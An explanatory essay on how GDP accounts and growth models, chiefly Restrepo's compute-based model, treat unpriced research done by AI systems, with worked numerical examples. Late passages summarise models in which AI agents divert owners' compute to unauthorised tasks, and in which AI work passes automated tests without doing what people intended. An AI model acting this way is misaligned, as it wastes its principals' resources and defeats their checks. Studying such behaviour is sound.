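# Non-market research by advanced AI systems and how economic growth models treat it

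## Unpriced research and the parts of a growth model

Non-market research is research whose results nobody sells at a price meant to cover their cost. Universities, governments and amateurs have long done some of it. Advanced AI systems could do much more, because their research needs little besides compute, meaning computing power and the chips and energy that supply it. Economists study long-run growth with growth models, which are equations relating an economy's output to its labour, capital, compute and knowledge. Unpriced AI research could enter these equations in several places, or not at all.

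In a case from October 2026, an unreleased Claude model at Anthropic, a US AI company, found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables, which refutes a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model needed 14 million tokens of output (a token is roughly a word fragment) and no human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation. Anthropic put the paper online under a licence that lets anyone copy it and build on it, including for profit, as long as they give credit. An economist compiling output statistics for that month would therefore find a cost of producing the result but no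 sale of it.

### Three cases with the same price

It is tempting to say that such a theorem has "no market value" and leave it there. But the phrase covers three different situations.

In one case, people use the result without paying for it. The 3-SAT algorithm may be an example, since computer scientists can read it, teach it and improve on it.

In another case, only AI systems want the result. For example, a population of AI agents might want to classify some family of algebraic objects, for reasons no person shares, and pass the results among themselves. This case excludes results that AI systems use to produce something people pay for. If a coding agent works out a lemma to finish a customer's program, the lemma serves human demand, which is what people want and can pay for, directly or through firms and governments that act for them.

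Sometimes no person or AI system has a use for the result. For example, a system left running on a forgotten server could keep using electricity to prove true but pointless statements about arithmetic until someone noticed.

Results can move between these situations, and it may take years to find out where one belongs. When OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis along with other AI-written manuscripts, it described them, in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, as "a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. Until they do so, an outsider will struggle to tell a result that nobody has got round to using from one that nobody will ever want. Prices give no help, because all three kinds of result can have a price of zero. (Research that only AI systems want might even acquire a price,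 if AI agents had money of their own and paid each other for it.)

### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. The United Nations publishes the international rules for compiling it in the System of National Accounts. A final good goes to its last user, while an intermediate good is used up in making something else. A producer's value added is its sales minus its spending on intermediate goods, and the value added of all producers sums to GDP.

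Suppose a power company sells 100 dollars of electricity to an AI lab, the lab sells 700 dollars of AI output to a tutoring firm, and the firm sells 2,000 dollars of lessons to households. GDP rises by 2,000 dollars, the value of the lessons. The value added is 100 dollars at the power company, 600 at the lab and 1,300 at the tutoring firm, which also totals 2,000 dollars. The electricity and the AI output are intermediate goods whose value is already included in the price of the lessons, so adding them separately would overstate GDP.

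Final use consists of final consumption, investment and exports (van de Ven, 2022). Consumption is spending on things that satisfy someone's wants, and investment is spending on assets that will help produce other things for years. The classification depends on the buyer as well as the item. In the US national accounts, a car is consumption when a household buys it and investment when a business does (US Bureau of Economic Analysis [BEA], 2019).

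The 2008 revision of the international standard also moved the boundary by starting to count research and development as investment. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat the training of AI models the same way, as investment in "model capital". They estimate that the United States used about 110 billion dollars of compute for training and AI research in 2025, assuming that compute splits about equally between research and serving users. Nearly all of that spending presumably aims at better products to sell, so the figure is a poor measure of non-market research, but it gives an idea of how much research compute already exists.

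LibreTexts' *Measuring Gross Domestic Product* explains that every market transaction in GDP needs a buyer and a seller. Anthropic's paper on the theorem has neither. At an invented price of 50 dollars per million tokens, the successful run would have cost 700 dollars, excluding staff time, failed attempts and the training of the model. Going by sales, statisticians would record nothing for the result. If they valued it at the sum of its costs, the method that United Nations guidance applies to non-market output, they would record roughly 700 dollars. Either figure would be the same whether every scheduling program in the world used the algorithm or nobody ever opened the paper.

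National accounts never treat AI systems as final users. According to Korinek and McKelvey, this is because the accounts are designed on the assumption that all production ultimately serves humans. Most AI output therefore counts as intermediate and is excluded from the final total.

### A growth model in three steps

Growth models reduce an economy to a few equations. The simplest makes output $Y$ from capital $K$ (machines, buildings, data centres) and labour $L$:

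$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives capital's share of income, and one third is a common choice. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 26 percent, and the next doubling, which costs twice as much, adds another 26 percent. Output goes either to consumption or to investment, so $Y = C + I$. The capital stock grows by investment minus whatever wears out:

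$$\dot{K} = I - \delta K$$

The dot means change per unit of time, and $\delta$ is the fraction of capital that wears out. With a fixed workforce and a fixed saving rate, all new investment eventually goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops.

Growth in rich countries has not stopped, and the usual explanation is better technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the growth of technology that makes labour more effective at about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. The second step adds a term for technology:

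$$Y = Z K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

$Z$ is productive knowledge, the stock of ideas that raises output from given inputs. If $Z$ grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows in the long run by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent a year, or 1.5 percent when $\alpha$ is one third. The extra half point arises because a more productive economy also builds more capital.

Research comes in at the third step, with an equation for how $Z$ itself grows:

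$$\frac{\dot{Z}}{Z} = \frac{R}{Z^{\beta}}$$

$R$ is research effort, and $\beta$, when it is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 2, an economy that has doubled its productive knowledge, $Z$, needs four times the research effort to keep $Z$ growing at the same rate. Steady growth therefore requires research effort to grow $\beta$ times as fast as $Z$, so 4 percent annual growth in effort supports 2 percent productivity growth. A single, lasting doubling of effort raises growth temporarily and eventually leaves $Z$ about 41 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, without changing the long-run growth rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, find the same kind of one-time gain when AI automates a fixed share of research tasks and the remaining tasks still need people.

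As long as research needs people, their numbers limit $R$. Once machines can do every research task, capital can replace researchers in the equation. Aghion and colleagues show that, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, income then becomes infinite in finite time, because knowledge raises output, output funds machines, and the machines produce more knowledge. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that the growth of compute is set outside the model, which breaks this loop, and gets steady exponential growth.

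None of these versions accounts for who wanted the research. $R$ rises by the same amount whether a system spends an hour on battery chemistry or on a theorem that no one will read, unless the modeller has decided beforehand to count only the battery work. This simplification was tolerable when salaried scientists did the research, since somebody had to think their work was worth a salary. It becomes a much larger assumption if AI systems do most of the research and choose some of the topics.

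### Non-rivalry, or why a useful theorem can be free

A good is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A theorem is non-rival, but an hour on a chip is rival because one job displaces another.

A firm that builds a second factory and hires a second workforce doubles its output without having to rediscover the production method. If $Z$ doubles along with $K$ and $L$, output quadruples. Economists call this increasing returns, and Aghion and colleagues credit the argument to Paul Romer's 1990 work.

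It also leaves no income to pay for $Z$. In a competitive economy, each unit of capital or labour earns what one more unit would add to output. In the equation above, capital therefore earns $\alpha Y$ in total and labour earns $(1-\alpha)Y$. These add up to $Y$, so nothing remains for whoever came up with the ideas. Research therefore needs support from outside ordinary competition, such as a patent, a trade secret, a state grant, or a company with its own reasons to publish.

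For the same reason, the price of an idea is a poor guide to its social value. One more reader of the 3-SAT paper costs Anthropic almost nothing, so competition would push the price of a copy to about zero no matter how useful the contents were. If the algorithm saved a million people 10 dollars each, its social value would be the total, 10 million dollars, but its price would still be about zero. How much the owner can charge depends on whether it can exclude people who don't pay. Anthropic can do that with Claude by refusing to run the model for them, but it chose not to exclude anyone from the proof.

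A spillover, in economics, is a benefit from research that reaches people who did not pay for it. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes AI models and datasets as partly non-rival, with benefits that spread through supply chains and groups of users. It finds that conventional accounts miss much of that value.

Not every free theorem is valuable, and a theorem that anyone may use can still take a lot of work to use. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code, with no readable paper.

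### Where unpriced research can enter

The most familiar place for non-market research is $R$. This fits Restrepo's definition of scientific work, which "does not deliver output" itself but makes later production more efficient. A free theorem counted this way adds nothing to output in the year it is proved. It raises output later, and only if somebody uses it, with the gain spread over everything it helps to produce.

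Research can also be consumption. A government that funds cosmology is buying knowledge that many citizens simply like to have, and the spending counts as consumption whether or not $Z$ ever changes. The modeller decides whether AI systems can consume in this sense. In the usual set-up, people consume and machines absorb investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, instead describes both humans and machines as entities that spend resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. In a companion talk, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) allows that such spending can be viewed as either consumption or investment. On this approach, research that only AI systems want could enter $C$. Total output would then include it immediately, though people might be no better off.

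Treating the research as investment also adds it to output in the year it happens, because it creates an asset with a future return. Investment differs from $R$ mostly in who owns the result. A company that keeps a trained model to itself collects the return, as it would on a building, whereas anyone can use published knowledge. Some projects produce both a private return and public knowledge. For example, a lab that gives away a proof may be investing in its reputation while adding to everyone's $Z$, and a modeler would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

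The last option is to leave the research out of the model, which seems right for results that nobody wants. The research still uses compute that could have gone into production, though. If output is proportional to the compute used in production, and a tenth of all compute goes to unwanted research, output is a tenth lower than it could have been. A modeller who leaves out the research but keeps its compute in the production equation will overstate output. Leaving out both gives the right figure for human purposes, but it hides a tenth of what the machines are doing.

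### Four positions

Positions differ on which of these parts of a growth model should account for non-market research by AI systems, and on what those systems are likely to do.

- Compute goes where human demand sends it, so AI systems will do little research that people do not pay for, and a growth model can safely leave that little out.
- Unpriced research belongs in a growth model whenever people or firms go on to use it, because it raises productive knowledge regardless of who paid.
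- AI systems could come to own resources and buy research for themselves, in which case their spending is demand like any other and belongs in consumption or investment.
- AI systems and humans could reach a state of disengagement, in which they trade little or nothing with each other, and then even an enormous amount of AI research might leave the output of the human economy about where it was.

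## The view that compute follows human demand

When an AI system spends an hour of compute on a theorem nobody wants, the owner of that compute gives up an hour of paid work. On the view that compute follows human demand, this lost income keeps such research rare. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume on transformative AI, gives the view its fullest mathematical form. The chapter is about wages and growth and does not discuss unwanted research, but its model assigns every unit of compute to some use, so it has implications for that research too.

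### Work by people and by compute

Restrepo starts with a list of every kind of work that contributes to output. The amount that gets done of one kind of work, $\omega$, is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is compute, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to match one person. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the capital share in the simple growth model above.) If matching one bookkeeper takes 5 units of compute, then 4 bookkeepers and 30 units of compute do the work of 10 bookkeepers.

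An infinite $\alpha$ means that computers cannot do the work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, arrives when every $\alpha$ has become finite, so that compute can do all economically valuable work. Some of that work may still take a lot of compute. Making up for the lack of a therapist's human touch, for example, might take an enormous amount, which the model represents as a high $\alpha$. For physical work, $Q$ stands for a bundle of compute and the energy that runs machines.

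A function $F$ combines all kinds of work into output, $Y = F(\{X(\omega)\})$. Doubling every kind of work doubles output. Increasing only one kind also raises output, but by less and less. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a conference talk, Restrepo calls $Y$ "output or utility", so $F$ covers both how the economy makes things and how much people value them. Total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end, for reasons outside the model. Markets are competitive, and compute and labour go wherever they add most to output.

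A theorem that nobody wants is not on the list of valuable work. If a modeller added it anyway, more work on it would not raise output, while the same compute could raise output elsewhere, so the theorem would get no compute. This argument is good as long as the owners of compute, or firms and governments acting for people, decide what the compute does. Restrepo's model assumes that they do.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

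Restrepo calls work $\omega_0$ a bottleneck if, on every path along which output $F$ grows without limit, either the amount of that work, $X(\omega_0)$, or the extra output from one more unit of it, $F_{\omega_0}$, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if there is at least one path on which output grows without limit while both of these stay below some ceiling.

Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, generating power and playing music, and its output is the square root of their product. If the amount of music stays at 1 while power rises from 100 to 10,000, output rises from 10 to 100 and the marginal value of music rises from 5 to 50. That value would keep rising as long as power did, so music is a bottleneck. If output were instead the sum of power and music, the marginal value of music would always be 1, and music would be supplementary.

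The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the chapter in a podcast episode (Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*). Benzell suggests thinking of bottlenecks as the kinds of work that other work cannot easily replace. This is a helpful intuition, but the formal definition is broader. Suppose output is $(\sqrt{X_1} + \sqrt{X_2})^2$, where $X_1$ is music and $X_2$ is power. Economists would call music and power good substitutes. Yet with music at 1 and power at 10,000, the marginal value of music is 101, and it rises without limit as power increases. Music is therefore still a bottleneck, even though it accounts for only about 1 percent of output.

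If people have even a slight taste for pure mathematics, and it enters $F$ the way music does here, then mathematics is a bottleneck and keeps getting more compute as the economy grows. The view that compute follows human demand is therefore compatible with a great deal of research that has no practical use, provided that people want it.

Restrepo's examples of possible bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people, national security and advancing science. Later in the chapter, he adds reducing existential risks, defending against asteroids and mastering fusion energy. His examples of possible supplementary work include literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. These are only illustrations, because the boundary depends on future people's preferences, the technology they have and the problems they face. Asteroid defence, for example, is a bottleneck if our descendants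 insist on ever better protection, but supplementary if they are satisfied with one good system of telescopes and rockets. So we cannot use the model today to predict which research will attract compute.

Fradkin reports that people at the NBER conference wanted a term other than "bottleneck", which they took to mean a small step in a production process that still needs a person. Exploring space, one of Restrepo's examples at the conference, is not a bottleneck in that sense.

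### Why compute takes over every bottleneck

The proof first shows that output has no upper limit. Suppose the economy divided its compute equally among all the kinds of work. Once every $\alpha$ is finite, doubling compute would at least double the work it does of each kind. Output would then be at least some fixed multiple of total compute, which grows without limit. The best allocation must produce at least as much output as this equal division.

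Suppose only people do some kind of bottleneck work. The number of people is fixed, so the amount of this work cannot grow without limit, and by the definition of a bottleneck its value must then rise without limit. It makes sense to use compute instead once the work is worth more than what the compute would produce elsewhere. If a unit of compute adds 3 dollars of output elsewhere, and matching a person for an hour takes 10 units, the switch is profitable once an hour of the work is worth more than 30 dollars. After AI methods have stopped improving, each further unit of compute is worth the same as the last or less, so this threshold does not keep rising with the value of the work. The value of the work therefore eventually passes the threshold, and compute is used for it.

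Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to automate. If an hour of live music is never worth more than $20 and the compute to replace it costs $30, musicians keep the work, even though AI systems could do it.

The result seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two countries gain when each specialises in what it does relatively well. Restrepo raises this objection with the textbook example of bread and wine. If AI systems made only bread and people made only wine, bread would become ever more abundant while the supply of wine stayed the same. Nobody would want that for long if wine were a bottleneck. The standard theory also recognises that a very large country may produce both goods while its small partner specialises.

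### Why output becomes proportional to compute

Once compute does some of every kind of work, a person's contribution is equivalent to the compute it saves. Restrepo adds this to the stock of actual compute to get a single pool of resources. If everything is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\right)$$

$H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$, the compute-equivalent units of that skill, is the compute needed to replace one of these people in the work they can do that requires the most compute. $A$, the output per unit of compute, is constant because doubling the pool of compute doubles the amount of every kind of work, which doubles output.

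For example, in the economy of power and music, output is again the square root of power times music, and matching one person's work takes 1 unit of compute in power and 4 in music. With 96 units of compute and one musician, whose work saves 4 units, the pool is equivalent to 100 units of compute. Output is highest when half the pool goes to each kind of work, which gives 50 units of power, 12.5 of music and an output of 25. Doubling compute to 192 units raises the pool to 196 and output to 49, nearly twice as much. Before AGI, if only the musician could play music, the same doubling would have raised output from 9.8 to 13.9.

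The musician earns 1 unit of output in both AGI cases, which is 4 percent of the total in one and 2 percent in the other. As compute grows, labour's share of income tends to zero. According to Restrepo, total wages do not fall below their level before AGI, since people could always set up a zone without it. Supplementary work that compute never takes over adds to output only up to a fixed limit, so in the long run output still grows in proportion to compute.

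Human demand directs research only when people can pay, and in this economy nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute. If few people own it, research follows the wants of a few rich people, plus whatever governments can fund through taxes. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, to spread the income. Either would also change which research people can pay for.

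### Compute spent on science

Science enters the model through productive knowledge, $Z$. Output becomes $Y = Z \cdot F$, and knowledge grows according to

$$\frac{\dot{Z}}{Z} = Z^{-\beta}\, G(\{X(\sigma)\})$$

This is the research equation from the previous section, with the research effort written out. $G$ combines all kinds of scientific work, $\sigma$, just as $F$ combines production work. Either scientists or compute can do each kind. Restrepo assumes that all scientific and production work is bottleneck work and that compute grows at a steady rate, $g_Q$.

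Suppose a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of compute goes to science. Research effort then ends up growing at the rate $g_Q$. As before, effort has to grow $\beta$ times as fast as knowledge to keep knowledge growing steadily, so knowledge grows at $g_Q/\beta$. Production compute also grows at $g_Q$, and every unit of it becomes more productive as knowledge improves. Adding the two rates gives the long-run growth of output:

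$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

If compute grows by 10 percent a year and $\beta$ is 2, knowledge grows by 5 percent a year and output by 15 percent. Without further science, output would grow by only 10 percent.

Growth of 15 percent would be extraordinary. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) reach that rate by 2030 only in their "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable.

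However, 10 percent is slow growth for compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses a doubling time of six months. With that doubling time and the same $\beta$, the formula gives output that grows eightfold every year. Actual output is growing nowhere near this fast, because the formula describes an economy in which compute already does every kind of bottleneck work and far exceeds human labour.

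Restrepo puts the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023, and a human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. By those figures, the brains of eight billion people do between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing as the machines. Machines would need 110 to 160 years to catch up at 10 percent growth, but only 8 to 12 years if they kept doubling every six months. This comparison makes the big assumption that brain operations are a fair measure of what it takes to replace people. Still, it suggests that the example of 15 percent growth applies either to a distant future or to one in which compute grew much faster beforehand.

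How much compute should go to science? Restrepo works out the share that maximises people's welfare over time:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{g_Q}{\beta\rho + (1+\beta)\gamma g_Q}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts future wellbeing, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With $\gamma = 2$, someone with twice as much consumption gets a quarter as much from an extra dollar. Using $g_Q = 10$ percent, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = 3$ percent, we get

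$$\lambda^* = \frac{0.10}{0.06 + 0.60} \approx 0.15$$

so about 15 percent of compute should go to science. (It is a coincidence that output also grows by 15 percent.)

The formula for the research share can be rewritten as the growth rate of knowledge, $g_Q/\beta$, divided by the interest rate at which this society would trade present for future consumption, $\rho + \gamma g_Y$. In the example, that is 5 percent divided by 33 percent, or about 15 percent. The interest rate is high because people expect to be much richer soon and so have little reason to give up consumption now. If $\gamma$ were 1 instead of 2, the research share would rise to about 28 percent. An economy that starts with little knowledge relative to its compute should put more than the long-run share into science at first and later lower its spending to that share.

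The July draft of *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) had a different formula, $1/(1+\beta+\rho)$, which would give about 33 percent for the same values of $\beta$ and $\rho$. The October version, used here, replaced it with one that accounts for $\gamma$ and the growth of compute.

The calculation gives the share of compute that a planner would devote to science on everyone's behalf, whether or not anyone sells the research. Competing firms would probably choose a smaller share, because much of the benefit would spill over to others. "Compute follows human demand" therefore should not be read as "compute follows sales". Governments or foundations might need to pay for a good part of the research for this economy to devote 15 percent of its compute to science.

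### Compute that helps neither production nor knowledge

In the model, compute is used either for production or for science that raises productive knowledge. We can add a third use, research that contributes to neither. Restrepo's chapter does not do this, so what follows is our own calculation from the model.

Let a constant share $n$ of all compute go to the third use, and let the rest be divided between production and science in the same proportions as before. Production compute is then $(1-n)$ times what it would have been. So is research compute, and since long-run knowledge is proportional to research compute raised to the power $1/\beta$, knowledge is lower by a factor of $(1-n)^{1/\beta}$. Multiplying the two effects gives

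$$\frac{Y_{\text{with loss}}}{Y_{\text{without loss}}} = (1-n)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $n = 20$ percent and $\beta = 2$, production compute is 20 percent lower than it would have been, knowledge is about 11 percent lower, and output is about 28 percent lower ($0.8^{1.5} \approx 0.72$). If the diversion began suddenly, output would fall by 20 percent at once. The rest of the loss would build up as knowledge fell behind, about half of it in the first seven years.

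The growth rate, however, stays at 15 percent, because it depends only on $\beta$ and the growth rate of compute, and the remaining compute still grows by 10 percent a year. The economy follows the same path as before, delayed by $-\ln(1-n)/g_Q$ years.

| Share of compute lost | Long-run output compared with no loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% lower | 6 months |
| 20% | 28% lower | 2.2 years |
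| 50% | 65% lower | 6.9 years |
| 90% | 97% lower | 23 years |

The unwanted research would not show up in growth rates, even if it took nine tenths of all compute. A modeller can therefore leave it out when studying growth rates, but not when studying how much people have to live on, unless $n$ is small.

The result also holds only if $n$ is constant. If the share of compute left for people shrinks by 2 percent each year as AI systems do more research of their own, useful compute grows by 8 percent a year instead of 10, and output by 12 percent instead of 15.

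### Where the supply of compute comes from

Lost compute doesn't affect growth in this model because compute grows at a rate nobody chooses. In *Discussion*, the published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to this assumption and urge economists to model how compute is produced. They point out that annual improvement in the performance per dollar of microprocessors fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have made up for a lot of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed the equivalent of a 45-fold increase. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and without progress in hardware or algorithms, twice as much compute would cost twice as much.

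Losing compute does more damage if people have to build it out of what the economy produces. Benzell notes that, with everything automated, growth depends on how much of its output a society saves and reinvests. A hypothetical economy without science might build new compute each year equal to 15 percent of its stock while 5 percent wears out, so its compute grows by 10 percent a year. If a fifth of that compute goes to unwanted research, output and investment fall by a fifth, new compute falls to 12 percent of the stock, and growth falls to 7 percent. After 20 years, the economy has 45 percent less compute than it would have had, and the gap keeps widening.

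*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes a similar loss in its model. AI work that passes automated tests but does not do what people intended uses up resources, which the model subtracts from the output available for consumption and investment. If this loss grows faster than productivity, the capital stock can shrink while measured output is still booming. The loss comes mostly from flawed products, not research, but unwanted research would have the same effect on investment.

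Research could also improve the AI systems that do research. In Restrepo's model, each $\alpha$ eventually settles at a fixed value, which rules this out in the long run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lets each unit of compute do more research as AI efficiency rises. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, this feedback leads to explosive growth when $\beta$ is below 1, but not when $\beta = 2$, as in the example above. In an explosive case, losing a fifth of compute would lengthen the run-up to the explosion by 25 percent, rather than leave growth unchanged.

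The growth rate stays unchanged only if compute grows regardless of how people use it. I would not rely on that result for any economy in which chips and power plants cost money.

### Running out of things to want

Thompson and colleagues also object that $F$ combines production with the benefit people get from consumption. Doubling all the work may well double the quantity of goods, but it need not double how much people value them. As incomes rise, people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education, and they reach a point where they want no more of some goods, even if those goods are almost free.

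Whether compute follows human demand matters more for unwanted research than for anything else in the model. In the economy of power and music, 400 units of compute (ignoring the musician) produce 100 units of output. Suppose people want no more than 100. If compute keeps growing by 10 percent a year, about half of it will have no human use after seven years. AI systems could use that half for whatever mathematics they chose without taking anything from people except energy and materials. The argument that there is always a better alternative to unwanted research would then no longer hold.

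There are two replies to the worry that people will run out of uses for compute. The first is that human wants might not run out. Fradkin suggests that the world needs only so many live music performances, whereas the universe offers far more to explore. As long as one such want remains, people will have a use for more compute. The evidence that Thompson and colleagues cite is also about people shifting their demand as they get richer, rather than wanting nothing more. The second reply is that owners would stop buying new chips once no one would pay to use them, so a large idle surplus would never build up. Satiation is therefore a serious problem for the view only if wants have a ceiling and someone keeps adding compute that no customer pays to use.

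People also pay for some goods, which economists call positional goods, because they want to be ahead of others. Two governments might each spend heavily on AI mathematics to be first with a famous proof. This is human demand, and compute would follow it, but if both governments doubled their spending, there would still be only one winner. Compute can therefore follow demand without the research being of much use.

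They also note that growth might run into shortages of things that compute cannot replace, such as rare earth minerals. Diverting compute would then do less harm. If the supply of minerals is fixed and output depends on the square root of production compute, the loss from diverting 20 percent of compute is 20 percent instead of 28. This assumes that the unwanted research uses none of the minerals, though chips contain some.

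Thompson and colleagues show that output can grow without limit if AI can do some set of tasks whose expansion is enough to sustain that growth, even if AGI does not do all work. In their example, every task is supplementary, so the economy can grow by expanding any one of them, and no particular branch of science is essential. An economy might grow for a very long time through better housing and medicine, without work on fusion or asteroids, if that is what people prefer.

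### When AI systems value research differently

Fradkin remarks that people can keep benefiting from space exploration however much compute they devote to it, but that humans and AI systems might differ in how much they value it. Benzell replies that he had read the paper as if "we only care about human utility", and grants that the question is important. Fradkin later describes the implicit planner in such a model as maximising human utility, not machine utility.

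This reading fits the mathematics. There is one function $F$, and no term in the model for what an AI system might want. Catalini and colleagues make the choice explicit by giving AI activity that serves no human purpose a weight in social welfare anywhere from 0, if AI is only a tool, to 1, if it is a successor to humanity. On Benzell's reading, Restrepo's weight is 0. (Giving AI systems purchasing power of their own would be a different change, since they could then direct compute whatever weight anyone put on their welfare.)

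A difference in values can reduce output as people value it, even when both people and AI systems want the research. Suppose people would devote 5 percent of compute to space exploration and 95 percent to everything else, and that these percentages are also the exponents on the two activities in $F$. Suppose AI systems would prefer to devote 60 percent to exploration. With that split, output as people value it would be about half of what it could be, even before counting any effect on productive knowledge. The share $n$ in the calculation above does not capture this loss, because all the compute would still go to activities people value, but too much of it would go to exploration.

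One argument that compute will follow human demand is that its owners will insist on a return, whatever AI systems prefer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines how far this pressure constrains AI agents when owners cannot directly enforce what they do. Each agent in the model values both its firm's profit and its score on an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. It diverts compute to that task until the profit lost by diverting one more unit equals the gain in score. The model could also be applied to unrequested research by treating it as the unauthorised task.

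To see how the condition determines $n$, suppose an agent controls 100 units of compute, and diverting one more unit is worth $30/(5+b)$ to it when it has already diverted $b$ units. If useful work earns 2 per unit, the agent diverts 10 units, so $n$ is 10 percent. If useful work earns 4 per unit, it diverts only 2.5. (The numbers are invented, but the formula has the shape that Pinter uses.)

Market prices help limit diversion. When agents divert compute, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms but does not affect the agents' scores. That risk makes useful work less attractive, and the economy can settle into either of two stable states, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

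Wages would no longer help in Restrepo's long-run economy. Output there is proportional to compute, and each unit of useful compute earns the same no matter how much compute agents divert. An agent would still lose profit by diverting compute, and that loss would grow as knowledge made compute more productive. Whether $n$ then shrinks depends on whether agents' taste for their own projects grows along with the loss, which neither model addresses.

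To estimate $n$, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the equations. Their central answers gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion, and their pessimistic ones gave much larger losses. AI models' estimates of how far AI agents would stray are weak evidence, and Pinter presents them as a way to make the assumptions explicit, not as a measurement.

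## The view that unpriced research counts because others use it

People and firms use many research results that they never paid for. On the view that use is what matters, a growth model should include these results, and the lack of a price is a poor measure of how much they contribute. The calculation of lost compute rests on the assumption that research outside human demand adds nothing to productive knowledge, which is reasonable for a theorem nobody ever uses but not for results that people do use. Economists developed the argument for counting unpriced research long before AI, when they asked why private companies do so little basic research.

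### Why markets underpay for research

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields, but the company that pays for it usually works in only a few of them. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) builds a growth model on this argument and gives the laser as an example. Printers used it from 1969, bar code scanners from 1974, eye surgeons from 1987 and DVD players from 1995. A company would have needed a stake in all of these businesses to collect the full benefit.

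In a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson stands by most of the 1959 paper. He still argues that basic research helps later inventors, that the range of inventions it helps is "unpredictable, but often large", and that its results should therefore be public. His one correction is that companies have sometimes managed to patent basic results.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow 1962) argues that private companies are likely to spend too little on research of any kind. Buyers cannot judge information until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Anyone who does buy it becomes the seller's competitor, because they can copy it at almost no cost. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed.

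Patents solve only part of the problem. Suppose costly tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests, and so does an inventor who decides to test chemically related metals. Arrow thought that a patent law that let the owner charge all of them would have to be impossibly complex. Even if such a law worked, the charge would deter some people from using the knowledge, although their use would cost the owner nothing.

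The benefit to the next inventor is central to Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. Because ideas are non-rival, every researcher can build on all of them at once. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) sets out the simplest version, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. This is the research equation from the first section with $\beta$ equal to zero. A new idea raises output and makes all later research more productive, but later researchers don't pay the person who had it.

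### A model with basic and applied research

Akcigit and colleagues distinguish basic research, which seeks understanding without a specific application in mind, from applied research, which tries to meet a recognised need. In their model, private firms do both, while tax-funded public laboratories do only basic research.

The model economy has ten industries with many products in each. A firm that succeeds in applied research makes a better version of some product and takes over its market. The improvement is larger on average if the product is "hot", meaning that a recent basic discovery still offers new ways to improve it. The average is 7.9 percent of the industry's productivity for a hot product and 5.0 percent for a cold one, so basic discoveries make applied research 58 percent more productive. This effect lasts about eight and a half years on average.

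A firm that makes a basic discovery can use it immediately in one of its own products. A public laboratory has no products, so its discovery raises output only when a firm's applied research builds on it, on average about five years later. Non-market research by AI systems would raise output in the same way if firms drew on it.

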